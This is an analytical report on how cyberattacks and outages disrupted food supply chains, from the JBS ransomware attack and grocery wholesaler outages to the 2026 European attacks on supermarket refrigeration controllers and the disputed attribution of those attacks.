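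The harm to farmers also depends on how full the plants already are. Tonsor said the same attack would have affected cattle prices less in a year like 2014, when plants had more capacity relative to the number of cattle. In 2021 cattle were plentiful and packers had been short of workers for months.

The wider spread looks like a windfall for the packers, and it led to lawsuits and federal investigations after both the Holcomb fire and the pandemic. Packer profits fall in Ma and Lusk's simulations, but their method guarantees this result. They keep each open plant at its old output and then calculate the processing cost that would make that output the most profitable choice. That cost rises by exactly as much as the spread, so each open plant earns what it did before, and total profits fall only because some plants are closed. The model therefore cannot show how much a packer with working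 plants gained from a rival's fire. Ma and Lusk are still right that a wider spread does not prove that packers manipulated the market, since the spread would widen even among thousands of small competitors.

### The Holcomb fire and the closures of 2020

JBS, Tyson, Cargill and National Beef slaughter about 85% of American grain-fed cattle. In 2019, the 22 largest of 670 plants handled 71.7% of all cattle, and the 12 largest handled more than half. Slaughter became concentrated in large plants mainly because they cost less to run per animal.

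In August 2019 a fire closed Tyson's beef plant at Holcomb, Kansas, which had about 5% of national capacity according to Ma and Lusk and 6% according to Schaefer (2023). Tyson resumed slaughter there in December. Until then cattle went to other plants, so the fire affected the spread between cattle and beef prices far more than it affected the supply of beef.

The Covid-19 pandemic left livestock producers with fewer plants to send their animals to. Green (2020) reports that more than 4,900 workers at 115 American meat and poultry plants caught the virus between 9 and 27 April 2020. Companies closed plants, and the retailers Kroger and Costco rationed meat. At the worst point, about 40% of beef and pork capacity was out of use. On 28 April President Trump invoked the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry, to keep plants open, but this did not bring sick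 workers back. Daily cattle slaughter ran 20–40% below the previous year's level for eight weeks, and the gap between cattle and wholesale beef prices grew by more than 250% from February to mid-May. Farm Policy News' *A Closer Look at U.S. Meat Production from USDA's Economic Research Service* (2020) shows that pork plants were still using only 76.4% of their capacity in the week to 12 June.

The last column of the table expresses each loss in weeks of normal national cattle slaughter.

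| Event | US cattle capacity stopped | Time to recover | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holcomb fire, 2019 | 5–6% | about 4 months | about 1 week, before counting cattle sent elsewhere |
| Plant closures, 2020 | about 40% at worst | 8 weeks or more | 1.6–3.2 weeks |
| JBS attack, 2021 | about 23% | 2 days | 0.06 weeks |

The attack stopped about four times as much capacity as the fire did, but so briefly that the total loss was far smaller. A fire destroys equipment and a pandemic removes workers for weeks, but the ransomware left JBS's lines, cold stores and staff intact, so the plants could restart as soon as the computers worked. If the attackers had also reached the backups, recovery might have taken weeks, as it did at Crystal Valley.

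### Would many small plants be safer?

After 2020, several American states and members of Congress proposed subsidies for smaller packers, believing that a less concentrated industry would withstand disruptions better. Ma and Lusk tested this by comparing three versions of the beef industry with about the same output under normal conditions. The first matches the industry in 2019, with 22 large plants, 33 medium and 615 small. The second has 30 large plants and no others. The third has 22,000 small plants, each slaughtering about 1,700 cattle a year.

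In each run of the model, every plant has the same chance of closing, whatever its size, and each closure is independent of the others. The model then adds up the output of the plants still open and calculates prices. Ma and Lusk ran it 1,000 times for each version of the industry at risks from 5% to 50%. In the basic version, the plants that stay open cannot raise their output.

If every plant has a 30% chance of closing, the industry loses about 30% of its output on average in all three versions. The structure affects how much the loss varies from run to run. With 30 equal plants, a direct calculation gives a 16% chance that the industry loses a fifth of its output or less, and an 8% chance that it loses more than two-fifths. With 22,000 small plants, almost exactly 30% close every time, so both chances are practically zero.

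So the better structure depends on which losses a government most wants to avoid. Small plants protect against the worst weeks, but at a high risk of closure they also rule out getting through with little disruption. At a low risk, such as 5%, small plants do best throughout. Their processing costs are a third higher than those of large plants. At a 30% risk, the combined benefit to farmers, packers and shoppers is about 8% lower with small plants than in the actual industry. A government that cares enough about avoiding severe losses might still prefer them.

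Letting the open plants increase output matters more than any of this. When Ma and Lusk allowed extra shifts and simpler cuts, at a much higher cost per animal, the average loss at a 30% risk fell from 29.8% to 16.6%, and losses above 20% disappeared. In that version, the actual industry did about as well as one with only small plants, and both did better than one with only large plants. This is arguably the paper's most useful result for deciding where to spend public money, and it favours spare capacity over small plants.

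### When the plants share a computer system

The model treats each plant's closure as an independent event. Ma and Lusk justify ignoring common ownership partly by arguing that shutdowns "occur at the plant, not ownership level". That was true of the Holcomb fire, but the attack on JBS stopped nine plants because they belonged to the same company, a few weeks before the paper came out in July 2021. JBS accounts for 23% of American cattle slaughter, while even the largest plants account for no more than about 5% each.

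A shared cause of failure, as in the earlier example of ten processors, removes most of the advantage of small plants. For plants that each close with probability *p*, the standard deviation of industry output (its typical distance from the average) is

$$\sqrt{p(1-p)\,\bigl[H + \rho(1-H)\bigr]}$$

Here *H* is the Herfindahl index of the plants divided by 10,000. The correlation between any two plants is ρ, which is zero if they fail independently. The table uses Ma and Lusk's three industries and a 30% risk. The correlation of 0.1 is arbitrary.

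| Industry | Independent plants | Correlation of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 22,000 small plants | 0.3 points | 14.5 points |
| Actual industry, 2019 | 7.3 points | 16.1 points |
| 30 large plants | 8.4 points | 16.5 points |

If the plants are independent, output varies 27 times as much in the industry of 30 large plants as in the industry of small ones. If the plants are even weakly linked, it varies only 14% more. Output is still steadier with small plants, which agrees with a footnote in which Ma and Lusk let the level of risk vary from one round to the next. But splitting an industry into thousands of firms gives little protection if they all rent the same scheduling program, and small firms are more likely than JBS to rent one.

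Sharing a computer system also affects which plants can help when one stops. After the fire, Tyson could send cattle to its other plants. JBS could not do this on the Tuesday because the same attack had stopped its other large beef plants, so USDA turned to competitors, whose computers were separate.

### Counting attacks on food companies

The Food and Ag-ISAC, through which food and farm companies share warnings about cyberattacks, counted 206 ransomware attacks on the sector in 2024 and 265 in 2025, according to *Food and ag sector weathers more ransomware attacks* (Johnson, 2026). *State of the Threat* (Food and Ag-ISAC, 2026), published in August, raises the 2025 figure to 295 and describes this as a 29% rise. That percentage fits the old count of 265. With 295 attacks, the rise would be 43%, unless the organisation has also revised the 2024 figure.

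The same report counts 227 attacks from January to July 2026, 62% more than the 140 in the same months of 2025. Most of the increase came in late 2025. The last five months of that year had 155 of its 295 attacks, or 31 a month, and the average for 2026 so far is 32.

The ISAC collects its numbers from public sources, from its members and sister organisations, and by monitoring the dark web, where ransomware groups publish the names of victims (The Record, 2025). A company that pays quickly and keeps quiet may never appear in them. The ISAC gives both better tracking and a real growth in attacks as reasons for the increase across all industries in 2025.

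Most attackers do not seem to target food companies specifically. They scan the internet for exposed systems or buy access from other criminals, and the food sector accounts for about 5% of victims in 2026. Victim counts also don't measure harm, because an attack that closes nine slaughterhouses counts the same as one that locks a small dairy's invoices.

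## Attacks on grocery wholesalers and retailers, 2024 to 2026

JBS lost so little output that existing stocks of meat could cover most of the gap, but an attack on a grocery wholesaler can cut shops off from food that is already in the warehouse. This happened in June 2025 to customers of United Natural Foods (UNFI), an American wholesaler that supplies Whole Foods and thousands of smaller shops. The Co-op in Britain had similar trouble in spring 2025, as did the Dutch-Belgian group Ahold Delhaize in October 2026.

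### Why a full warehouse cannot ship

A shop's order normally passes through two computer systems. The ordering system receives it, checks it against the stock, works out the price and later produces the invoice. The warehouse management system records where each pallet is, gives a worker the slot to go to and the number of cases to take, and assigns the finished load to a lorry.

To save space, many warehouses put a new pallet in whichever slot is free, so two pallets of the same soup can end up at opposite ends of the building. United Natural Foods' *Form 10-K* (2025), its annual report to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), lists 52 warehouses with an average area of 570,000 square feet, about seven football pitches. Together they offer some 230,000 products. When a warehouse's computer system is off, workers have to search for the right pallet, and they may not know which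 yoghurt expires first or which shop ordered it. Paper lists help if somebody has a recent copy of the stock records. Some of the company's sites pick dry groceries entirely by machine, and workers there may have no practical way to do it by hand.

UNFI had plenty of food. At the start of August 2025 it held stock worth $2,095 million, according to the quarterly results from United Natural Foods (2025), and in the previous 13 weeks it had sold goods that cost it $6,666 million. Its stock would therefore last

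$$\frac{2{,}095}{6{,}666/91} \approx 29 \text{ days}$$

at the normal rate of sale. The average hides big differences between milk and vitamins, and it includes stock in UNFI's own supermarkets. Still, UNFI had roughly four weeks of goods, far more than the few days of flour and grain at British mills. A shop could not use any of it until UNFI loaded it onto a lorry.

### The attack on United Natural Foods

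UNFI found an intruder in its computers on 5 June 2025 and took systems offline to contain the damage. In its filings, the company wrote that it took "certain" systems offline, while CyberScoop's *United Natural Foods loses up to $400M in sales after cyberattack* (2025) describes a complete shutdown of the network. Customers could not use the main electronic ordering system for about ten days.

In the meantime, UNFI processed orders manually, as Cybersecurity Dive (2025) reported. Shops tracked deliveries with pen and paper, according to local news reports cited in The Record's *United Natural Foods says week-long cyber incident will impact quarterly income* (2025). Some Whole Foods stores had empty shelves and freezers, and some food spoiled.

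Electronic ordering resumed on 16 June. Ten days later, United Natural Foods (UNFI) reported in its *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice that American companies file after important events, that its core ordering and invoicing systems were working and that it was shipping regularly across its network. By mid-July, deliveries were at or near their earlier level, though some warehouses lagged. Three weeks is probably the fairest single estimate of how long the disruption lasted.

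UNFI did not name an attacker in the June notice, and its executives did not mention a ransom when they discussed the losses with investors in July. CyberScoop links the attack to Scattered Spider, a criminal group that hit dozens of companies that year, but nobody had claimed responsibility by late June.

#### How much did UNFI fail to deliver?

In July, United Natural Foods (2025) estimated that the attack would reduce its sales by $350 million to $400 million and its net income by $50 million to $60 million, before any insurance payment. UNFI spent about $20 million on manual workarounds and $5 million on investigators, lawyers and repairs. It expected its insurance to be adequate but did not expect the money until its next financial year. The policy covers UNFI's own losses, so a grocer who lost a week's sales would generally need separate cover.

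UNFI sells about $87 million of goods a day, so its loss was equivalent to 4.0 to 4.6 days of sales. If the loss was spread over the three weeks to 26 June, sales fell by about a fifth, similar to the drop that Maersk's chairman reported after NotPetya. If it all came in the ten days without electronic ordering, sales fell by 40–46% in that time. The second estimate fits better with the empty freezers, but it may still understate the worst days, because shops that restocked heavily afterwards would have hidden part of the loss.

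Manual work therefore kept a good deal of food moving, but the average gives little indication of what any one shop received, since a grocer who gets 60% of an order may get none of the milk.

### Which customers could switch?

Whole Foods was probably the customer least able to switch distributors. UNFI's annual report does not name its largest customer, but the description fits Whole Foods. This customer accounts for about 25% of sales, or nearly $8 billion a year, and has a distribution agreement that runs until May 2032. A rival such as KeHE, another large natural-food distributor, would have had to find stock, lorries and workers to supply an extra $22 million of goods a day with almost no notice. The agreement mainly covers non-perishable goods, along with some cheese, deli food and speciality meat, so most of Whole Foods' fresh produce presumably kept arriving from other suppliers.

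Many smaller customers have no written agreement with UNFI and buy one order at a time. They were free to buy elsewhere, but a new wholesaler has to open an account, check the shop's credit, match its product codes and fit it into a delivery round. UNFI also offers tills, shelf labels, payment processing, data hosting and own-label goods, so an independent grocer who buys several of these depends on it for much more than deliveries. Shops that already split their purchases between two wholesalers were best placed to cope, since they only had to enlarge their order with the other.

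UNFI's results give some indirect evidence of which customers bought from other suppliers. The table shows year-over-year sales growth, adjusted for an extra week in the 2024 figures.

| UNFI division | Three quarters before the attack | Quarter of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Natural and organic wholesale | +9.2% | +9.2% |
| Conventional wholesale | +2.0% | −6.1% |
| UNFI's own supermarkets | −2.2% | −1.7% |

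Natural and organic sales grew as fast as before, which suggests that customers for these products waited and then restocked, although sales might have grown faster without the attack. Conventional sales went from growth to decline, which is consistent with ordinary supermarkets buying these goods from other wholesalers. UNFI was also shrinking its warehouse network that year, so the attack may not explain the whole decline.

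More surprisingly, sales at UNFI's own 75 supermarkets fell no faster over the quarter than before. UNFI supplies these shops, which trade as Cub Foods and Shoppers, mainly from six of its warehouses. Shops keep some dry goods on the shelf and in the back room, many makers of bread and soft drinks deliver directly, and shoppers who cannot find one brand often buy another. UNFI may also have served its own shops first, but it has published nothing on this.

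Few customers seem to have left permanently. United Natural Foods (2025) reported sales of $7.84 billion for the quarter ending 1 November, only 0.4% less than a year earlier, though sales had been growing by 5.5% before the attack.

#### One platform for 52 warehouses

UNFI can normally move work between warehouses when bad weather or a surge in orders overwhelms one of them. This helped little in June because UNFI had shut down systems that the warehouses shared.

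UNFI is converting its warehouses to a single warehouse management and supply chain platform. This makes it easier for one site to fill another's orders and leaves the security team with fewer programs to protect, but it also means that a faulty update or an intruder could stop every site. Keeping several warehouse systems would not remove that risk, since the attack disrupted deliveries across the network before UNFI had finished the conversion.

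### When the shared supplier sells software

On 21 November 2024, ransomware hit Blue Yonder, an American company that sells forecasting and warehouse software, and disrupted customers in very different businesses. The British supermarket chain Morrisons lost the system that managed its fresh food warehouses and had to use a backup process, and some of its shops ran short of stock. Starbucks kept selling coffee but lost the program that recorded its employees' shifts, so managers in North America had to track hours by hand.

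A supplier's failure can therefore cause a food shortage at one customer and a payroll problem at another, depending on what each has bought. It may also leave some customers unaffected. The attack affected computers that Blue Yonder used to run software for some of its clients, and the company reported no suspicious activity in its separate public cloud service. Sainsbury's, another British customer, said it had contingency plans. Far fewer grocers were in trouble than Blue Yonder's client list would have suggested.

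On 19 July 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike update, not an attack, crashed Windows computers, including checkouts at the Australian supermarket chains Woolworths and Coles. Starbucks also had problems with orders placed through its app. Warehouses could deliver food to shops that had no working tills to sell it. The trouble at food shops mostly lasted hours, so shelves stayed full. The same fault would have been far more serious if it had disabled warehouse computers for as long as UNFI's were down, because it would have hit companies with otherwise separate systems at the same time.

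### Marks & Spencer, the Co-op and the Scottish islands

Criminals disrupted two British retailers within about ten days of each other in April 2025. Marks & Spencer, which sells clothes and food, stopped taking online orders for more than six weeks. Its food shops stayed open but had gaps on the shelves, and it wasted more food than usual because it was managing stock by hand. The company expected the attack to reduce its operating profit by about £300 million before insurance and other savings.

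The Co-op, which has about 2,300 food shops, shut down some of its systems when it discovered intruders at the end of April 2025. Deliveries fell and many shelves emptied. The company began restoring its ordering system in mid-May, and later estimated that the attack had cost it £206 million in sales and £80 million in profit in the first half of the year. The lost sales equal roughly ten days of trade at its food shops.

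Most customers who found empty shelves at the Co-op could walk to another supermarket, but on some Scottish islands the Co-op is the only sizeable food shop, and the nearest alternative may be a ferry ride away. The Co-op responded by sending its 12 most remote "lifeline" shops three times the volume of available goods, and another 20 remote shops twice the volume.

Protecting people with no other shop took little stock from other branches. If all shops were the same size, the extra deliveries would equal the normal share of 44 shops (two extra shares for each of the 12 and one for each of the 20), or less than 2% of what the Co-op had to distribute. Island shops are often small, so the true share was probably lower. But the measure depended on someone knowing which shops had no competitor nearby. A program that allocates stock by past sales might not take this into account.

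### Ahold Delhaize in October 2026

Ahold Delhaize owns Albert Heijn, which is the largest supermarket chain in the Netherlands, as well as Delhaize in Belgium and American chains including Food Lion and Stop & Shop. Its Dutch systems began to fail on the afternoon of Sunday 11 October 2026. Martin (2026), in *Cyber incident hits grocery stores in US, Netherlands and Belgium*, reported disruption to warehouses, online orders and prices in shops. Albert Heijn's electronic shelf labels showed promotions that had ended.

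Ahold Delhaize (2026) confirmed on 19 October that the cause was malicious and that it had taken systems offline as a precaution, which affected most of its brands in Europe and the United States. Every shop stayed open, as the company stressed, but the attack paralysed deliveries for a time and left shelves empty in some Albert Heijn and Delhaize shops, according to The Brussels Times' *Cyberattack to cost Ahold Delhaize up to €250 million in lost sales* (2026). In the United States, the attack seems to have mainly disrupted online shopping. Transport Online's *Ahold Delhaize verwacht tot 250 miljoen euro omzetverlies na cyberaanval* (2026) lists logistics among the affected operations only for Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg.

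Belgian online orders were working again by 19 October, while Albert Heijn's were down for eleven days, according to trend.at's *Hacker-Angriff kostet Supermarkt-Riesen Ahold Millionen* (2026). The disruption was hardest on people who cannot leave home. Martin mentions a housebound Stop & Shop customer who could not find out when her delivery would come.

On 4 November, Ahold Delhaize estimated that it would lose €200–250 million of sales in the last three months of the year because of the cyberattack. It expected operating profit to be €75–100 million lower, with the cost of the response and repairs still to come. Its chief executive, Frans Muller, said the company had contained most of the disruption within two weeks but was still working "to fully restore our normal operations" (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Cyberattack to cost Ahold Delhaize up to €250m in lost sales*).

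The lost sales are small for a group of this size. Analist.nl's *Marktcommentaar* gives third-quarter sales of €23.1 billion, or about €250 million a day, so the attack cost the group no more than about one day's sales. If the whole loss fell in Europe, where the group makes roughly two-fifths of its sales, it would equal about two days' sales there. The lost profit is proportionally larger, at 8–11% of the previous quarter's operating profit. At Ahold's usual operating margin of about 4%, losing €250 million in sales would reduce profit by only €10 million, but a supermarket that sells less still pays its staff and rent, and may also throw away fresh food.

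#### Was it right to switch everything off?

JBS, UNFI, the Co-op and Ahold Delhaize all shut down some of their own systems, so part of each outage was a precaution. Muller says the investigation has confirmed that Ahold Delhaize's shutdown was the right decision. Outsiders cannot check this because the company has not published what the attackers did or whether they asked for a ransom.

Muller's view has some support in Britain, where the Co-op acted early and restored its ordering faster than Marks & Spencer reopened its website. However, the comparison is weak because the two retailers run very different businesses. A precautionary shutdown would also do less harm if warehouses could keep working while cut off from the rest of the company.

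### How the cases compare

The market shares in the table are approximate shares of national grocery sales, and the durations cover the main disruption to food.

| Case | Market share | Duration | Did shelves empty? | Sales lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike update, 2024 | Many firms | Hours to days | No | No total for food |
| Blue Yonder attack, at Morrisons, 2024 | 8–9% of Britain | Weeks | In some shops | Not published |
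| Marks & Spencer, 2025 | 4% of Britain | Weeks | Partly | No separate food figure |
| Co-op, 2025 | 5% of Britain | 2 weeks or more | In many shops | About 10 days |
| UNFI, 2025 | 3% of the US | 3 weeks | In some shops | 4–5 days |
| Ahold Delhaize, 2026 | 38% of the Netherlands (Albert Heijn) | About 2 weeks | In some shops | About 1 day, whole group |

UNFI's annual sales equal only 3% of American grocery sales, but about a third of the $90 billion part of the trade that it aims to serve, which includes natural, organic and speciality grocers. An organic food shop in a small town may have no other wholesaler that stocks what it sells. National market share is more useful for judging whether competing supermarkets could feed a failed chain's customers. If the Co-op stopped selling altogether, its rivals would have to sell about 5% more to replace it, which they could probably manage with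 extra deliveries and longer shifts. Albert Heijn's rivals, with the other 62% of the Dutch market, would have to sell 61% more to replace it, and none of them keeps enough lorries and warehouse staff idle for that. Fortunately for Dutch shoppers, Albert Heijn's shops stayed open and still received some goods.

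## The 2026 attacks on supermarket refrigeration in Europe

On the night of Sunday 11 October 2026, hours after Ahold Delhaize's Dutch systems began to fail, freezers in hundreds of French supermarkets started to heat the food inside them. Attackers had gained access to the controllers, the small computers that run a shop's refrigeration, and changed the settings. Unlike the attack on UNFI, which had kept food in the warehouse, this one spoiled food already in the shops, though suppliers could still deliver more. Three weeks later, similar attacks hit about a dozen countries.

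### How one controller runs a shop's freezers

A supermarket's chilled cabinets, freezers and cold rooms usually share a few compressors in a back room. Sensors in each cabinet measure the temperature, and one central controller supervises them all. *Refrigeration as Critical Infrastructure* (Doriane, 2026), an analysis for the French security company Onyphe, describes how operators use controllers from the Danish manufacturer Danfoss to watch the equipment, set target temperatures, review alarms and change other settings from a web page.

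A freezer also needs regular defrosting. Each time a customer opens the door, moist air gets in, and the water in it freezes onto the metal coil that cools the cabinet. The ice blocks the flow of cold air, so the controller periodically stops the cooling and warms the coil, often with an electric heater, until the ice melts. A normal defrost is short enough for the food to stay frozen.

Technicians want remote access because freezers also break down when the shop is closed. An alarm at 3 a.m. can reach a technician at home, who may be able to fix the fault without driving in. Remote access also lets one contractor look after many shops. American agencies quoted by Matishak (2026), in *Harden cooling systems now, feds warn critical infrastructure operators amid attacks*, list other uses, including energy savings and continuous temperature records, which help a shop show that its food has stayed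 cold.

The attackers misused these ordinary functions. DomainTools Investigations' *European Refrigeration Systems Cyber Sabotage* (2026) points out that such an attack may consist entirely of legitimate commands, which the controller carries out as designed. There may be no malicious software to detect, and an intruder's change of settings can look much like a technician's in the controller's records. The result was worse for the food than a power cut, in which an insulated freezer warms slowly, because these freezers were heating themselves.

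### About 700 French sites in one night

CERT-FR, France's government computer emergency team, reports that the attack affected about 700 retail sites (*Activités cyber offensives menées par des acteurs iraniens liés au CGRI*, 2026). Most belonged to large retailers, including Casino, Leclerc, Coopérative U, Metro, Carrefour and Intermarché. The attack also hit several small butchers, an abattoir and some cooperative food factories. It destroyed a lot of food and started fires in at least 15 places in the middle of the night, when many of the buildings were presumably empty.

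Temperatures reached 50°C for about six hours, according to *France blames Iran for last month's cyberattack on supermarket fridges* (Associated Press, via ABC News, 2026). DomainTools Investigations describes an eight-hour defrost at an Intermarché in Gradignan, near Bordeaux.

Early reports gave much lower figures. On the afternoon of 12 October, RTL's *Mode dégivrage activé à distance, millions d'euros de pertes* (2026) counted 150 to 200 Intermarché shops and several dozen Coopérative U shops. *Cyberattack disrupts refrigeration at hundreds of French supermarkets* (Martin, 2026) repeated the broadcaster BFMTV's higher count of about 300 Intermarché and Netto shops (the two chains have the same owner) and fewer than 100 Coopérative U shops. By 15 October the figure was about 700, according to *Supermarket Refrigeration Attack Widens to Copeland, Dixell Controllers* (Kovacs, 2026).

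The early counts were probably low because they covered only the first two retail groups to speak publicly, while the later figure includes at least four more. Many French supermarkets are also independently owned, so a head office may have had to hear from each owner before it could give a total.

#### Several million euros, or tens of millions?

Estimates of the loss differ even more than the counts. Xinhua's *French FM blames Iran's IRGC for supermarket cyberattack* (2026) puts the loss from the whole attack at several million euros, again citing BFMTV. But according to ABC News, Intermarché alone reported losses of "tens of millions of euros" in a single day.

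The gap is clearer per shop. If "several million" means €5 million, the 700 sites lost about €7,000 each. If Intermarché lost €20 million at 300 shops, each lost about €67,000. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a typical shop sells €40,000 of goods a day, half of them chilled or frozen, and holds four days' stock of chilled and frozen food. It then has €80,000 of food at risk, at shelf prices. The higher estimate would mean the average shop lost most of that food, while the lower would mean it lost less than a tenth, which is hard to believe if its freezers spent six hours at 50°C.

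The two figures may also cover different losses. Shop directors cited in *The Cold Chain on Fire*, an investigation by the French security company Sekoia, included lost business as well as spoiled food when they spoke of tens of millions. The lower figure may be an early one, since RTL was already reporting millions in its headline on the first day. But a retailer that hopes to recover its losses from an insurer or a supplier has a reason to give a high estimate. Tens of millions for all the chains together seems more likely than several million, but nobody has published an audited total.

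### The second wave, and the blood service

The second wave came on the night of 1–2 November. *European Refrigerator Controller Redux* (Austin, 2026), an analysis for Censys, a company that scans the internet for connected devices, listed at least seven large supermarket chains, along with butchers and small grocers. The affected businesses were in Belgium, Estonia, Ireland, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Sweden. *Over 100 European Stores Hit as Supermarket Fridge Attacks Return* (Kovacs, 2026) put the number of shops at more than 100. DomainTools Investigations added Portugal, as well as Romania, Germany, Finland and Italy, where incidents came to light by 3 November. That makes 11 countries, or 12 with Britain.

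On the same night, someone tampered with cold rooms at three sites of the French blood service. Sekoia reports that the intruders had set the rooms' target temperature to 110°C before staff stepped in. No blood products were damaged.

In Britain the victims were meat companies. Intruders gained access at some of them, although DomainTools Investigations calls these cases attempted intrusions. According to Xinhua's *British food supply chain businesses affected by cyberattack* (2026), two members of the Association of Independent Meat Suppliers found their refrigerators defrosting unexpectedly, and a third reported temperatures of up to 100°C. That figure may be the controller's setting rather than the air temperature. The units were empty, so no food was lost. The National Cyber Security Centre described the national impact as "minimal" (Reynolds and Davis, *UK meat processing firms hit amid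 fridge and freezer cyber attacks*, 2026).

British supermarkets had some warning. Ingham (2026), in *Tens of thousands of UK fridges secured from hackers in secret drive*, reports that they assigned IT staff to work on a security flaw found in late October. This may partly explain why the known British victims were meat suppliers and not supermarket chains, though British shops may simply have had fewer exposed controllers.

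The European Commission held two emergency meetings on 3 November and called the attacks "not isolated", according to Xinhua's *EU says supermarket cyberattacks not isolated, investigations ongoing* (2026). The next day it issued a joint statement with the EU's cybersecurity agency, Europol's cybercrime centre and the networks through which national authorities handle such incidents. They urged organisations to protect their systems immediately. CERT-SE's *EU varnar för cyberincidenter i kyl- och fryssystem* (2026), a summary from Sweden's computer emergency team, advises companies to check whether the current warnings cover their equipment, follow the advice of national authorities and suppliers, and install security updates quickly. It also reminds manufacturers that they have been required since 11 September to report serious incidents and flaws that attackers are using.

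The American government issued its own warning on 5 November. US investigators were already looking into an unexplained case from August, when freezers at several shops on US military bases suddenly switched to defrosting or heating. Matishak reports that it is unclear whether the August case was related to the European attacks; if it was, the French shops were not the first to be attacked.

### Rival chains with the same equipment

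Some Carrefour, Leclerc and Intermarché shops had refrigeration controllers from the same few makers, although the three chains compete and a study of concentration in French grocery retailing would count them as separate firms. Investigators first identified Danfoss equipment, then found that the attack had also reached controllers sold under the names Copeland and Dixell. Dixell is a Copeland brand, so the three names belong to two manufacturers.

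Each shop had installed the same product, and the attackers seem to have reached the shops' devices one by one. When ransomware hit Blue Yonder, its customers instead lost a service that the company ran for them. Danfoss also offers a centrally hosted web service, according to Doriane, but the scans after the attack concerned a different version, which runs on the retailer's own network. A break-in at a central service could in principle affect every customer, including those whose own shops are well protected.

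A shop was in danger only if it had one of these controllers and an outsider could reach the controller from the internet. The 700 sites were about 7% of France's 10,000 supermarkets, so the simplest model of common-cause failure, in which the shared cause stops every unit, would badly overestimate the extent of such an attack.

#### How many could outsiders reach?

Censys searched for one type of Danfoss control panel and found 2,991 that anyone could reach over the internet on 11 October, 1,825 of them in France. *France* (Poireault, 2026) covers the events that followed.

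| Danfoss panels reachable from the internet | 11 October | 12 October | 14 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 1,825 | 1,781 | 537 |
| Other countries | 1,166 | not given | 966 |

Only 44 of the French panels went offline within a day, but 71% were offline within three. Elsewhere the number online fell by 17%. (The article dates both foreign figures three days earlier than the table does, but 1,166 must be the figure for 11 October, because it equals that day's total minus France's 1,825.) French owners had seen the pictures of ruined food and acted within days. Many owners in other countries did not, and the second wave came less than three weeks later.

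These numbers count devices that a scanner could find, not shops. Bitsight, a company that rates other firms' security, warns in *Supermarket refrigeration cyberattacks* that published exposure counts were inflated and points to honeypots, decoy devices researchers set up to attract attackers. Taken at face value, the figures suggest that the attackers affected at most about 38% of the exposed French panels, and a smaller share if many of the 700 sites used Copeland equipment. Removing the decoys would raise the share.

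### What researchers had already warned about

Danfoss had fixed three security flaws in its controllers in March and August 2025, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA published an advisory about them that year. About a year later, the industrial security company Claroty showed how serious the flaws were by demonstrating that someone who had taken over a controller could switch off the cooling while the controller kept reporting normal temperatures to staff, as Martin explains. Claroty counted more than 2,700 devices exposed to the internet, and Censys counted 2,991 on the day of the attack. Their methods differed, so the totals are not strictly comparable, but they do not suggest that many owners had disconnected their devices in response to the warnings.

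False temperature readings would be more dangerous than overheated freezers. A shop assistant who finds a cabinet at 50°C throws the food away, but if the display shows −18°C, fish that thawed and froze again overnight could go on sale in the morning. The temperature records would not reveal the thaw, because they come from the same controller. Even after an attack is discovered, a manager who no longer trusts the records may have to discard safe food. Published descriptions of the 2026 attacks concentrate on freezers that visibly overheated, and it is not clear whether the attackers falsified any readings.

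### Old software or default settings?

Investigators disagree about how the attackers got in. Sekoia, which studied the attacks partly with its own decoys, blames Danfoss controllers whose owners had not installed security updates. DomainTools Investigations holds that the affected systems still had their default passwords and settings. It calls the method "trivial" and thinks anyone who found the devices could have used it.

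Danfoss's statement supports Sekoia's account. The company said that most affected controllers were either older models that no longer received updates or newer ones with outdated software. This explanation suits Danfoss because it puts much of the responsibility on customers, but the scans are consistent with it. Poireault reports that 74% of the exposed panels in France, or about 1,350 devices, lacked the latest security fixes. That is more than enough to account for all 700 sites. But the attackers could still have got in through unchanged passwords, since an owner who never updates a controller probably never changed its password either.

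Both explanations could be right, each for different equipment. Sekoia deliberately left out the Copeland and Dixell systems, while DomainTools Investigations discusses those as well as the Danfoss systems.

The difference affects which remedy a shop should choose, because a software update does not change a default password, and a new password may not stop someone who exploits a software flaw. The oldest controllers have no update available. Disconnecting the controller from the public internet protects it in all these cases, and most French owners who reacted appear to have done this. Censys found that the numbers of updated and outdated panels had fallen by about the same proportion, which would not have happened if many owners had updated their controllers and left them online. Its researchers wrote that "there is no reason these should be directly connected to the Internet".

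Disconnecting is also less disruptive than the shutdowns at JBS or UNFI, because a freezer does not need the internet to stay cold. The shop does lose remote repairs and possibly the night alarm for ordinary breakdowns. It can keep both by letting technicians in through a protected connection, but somebody has to set this up and maintain it. In France, it was apparently unclear who was responsible for this. Intermarché's owner said that Danfoss managed the affected systems, while Danfoss pointed to the age of the equipment and its software.

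### Who attacked the freezers?

On 9 November France blamed Iran for the October attack. CERT-FR names Shahid Kaveh, a cyber unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and publishes four pieces of evidence:

- The attackers' servers had also scouted industrial equipment at small power and water plants, using techniques that investigators associate with the unit.
- The attackers found the controllers with a search tool that the unit habitually uses.
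- CyberbanNews, a propaganda outlet linked to the unit, was covering the attack by 13 October.
- Investigators found traces of Farsi on the servers.

Prosecutors in Paris added that they had found internet addresses linked to devices in Iran.

Some of this evidence is weak. Other groups can use the same search tool, Farsi text is easy to plant as a false trail, and newspapers had widely reported the attack by 13 October. The servers are better evidence, if French investigators are right about who did the earlier scouting. The unit's history also fits, because it had claimed responsibility for a campaign in March and April 2026 that hit industrial equipment, including refrigeration systems in Israel. France's intelligence services took part in the assessment and may know more than they can publish.

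France has rarely accused another state of a cyberattack, but it blamed Iran for the supermarket refrigeration hack. It summoned Iran's ambassador, promised to seek European sanctions and requested international arrest warrants (Poireault, 2026, *France Blames Iran for Supermarket Fridge Hack*). Xinhua reported that Iran had made no official comment by the end of that day.

Five days earlier, two pro-Russian groups, NoName057(16) and Z-Pentest, had claimed the attacks in a video that Italian television broadcast. Lazzaroni (2026), in *Deux groupes de hackers prorusses revendiquent les cyberattaques des frigos*, notes that both groups had taken an interest in such installations long before October, although nobody has proved they were responsible. DomainTools Investigations found nothing in the video that was not already public, and groups like these gain attention even from false claims.

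Romania's national cybersecurity director disagreed with both accounts. He called the incidents technically unsophisticated and said he did not suspect a state. The method does seem to have been simple, but that is weak evidence of who used it, because a government unit has no reason to use a difficult method when an easy one works.

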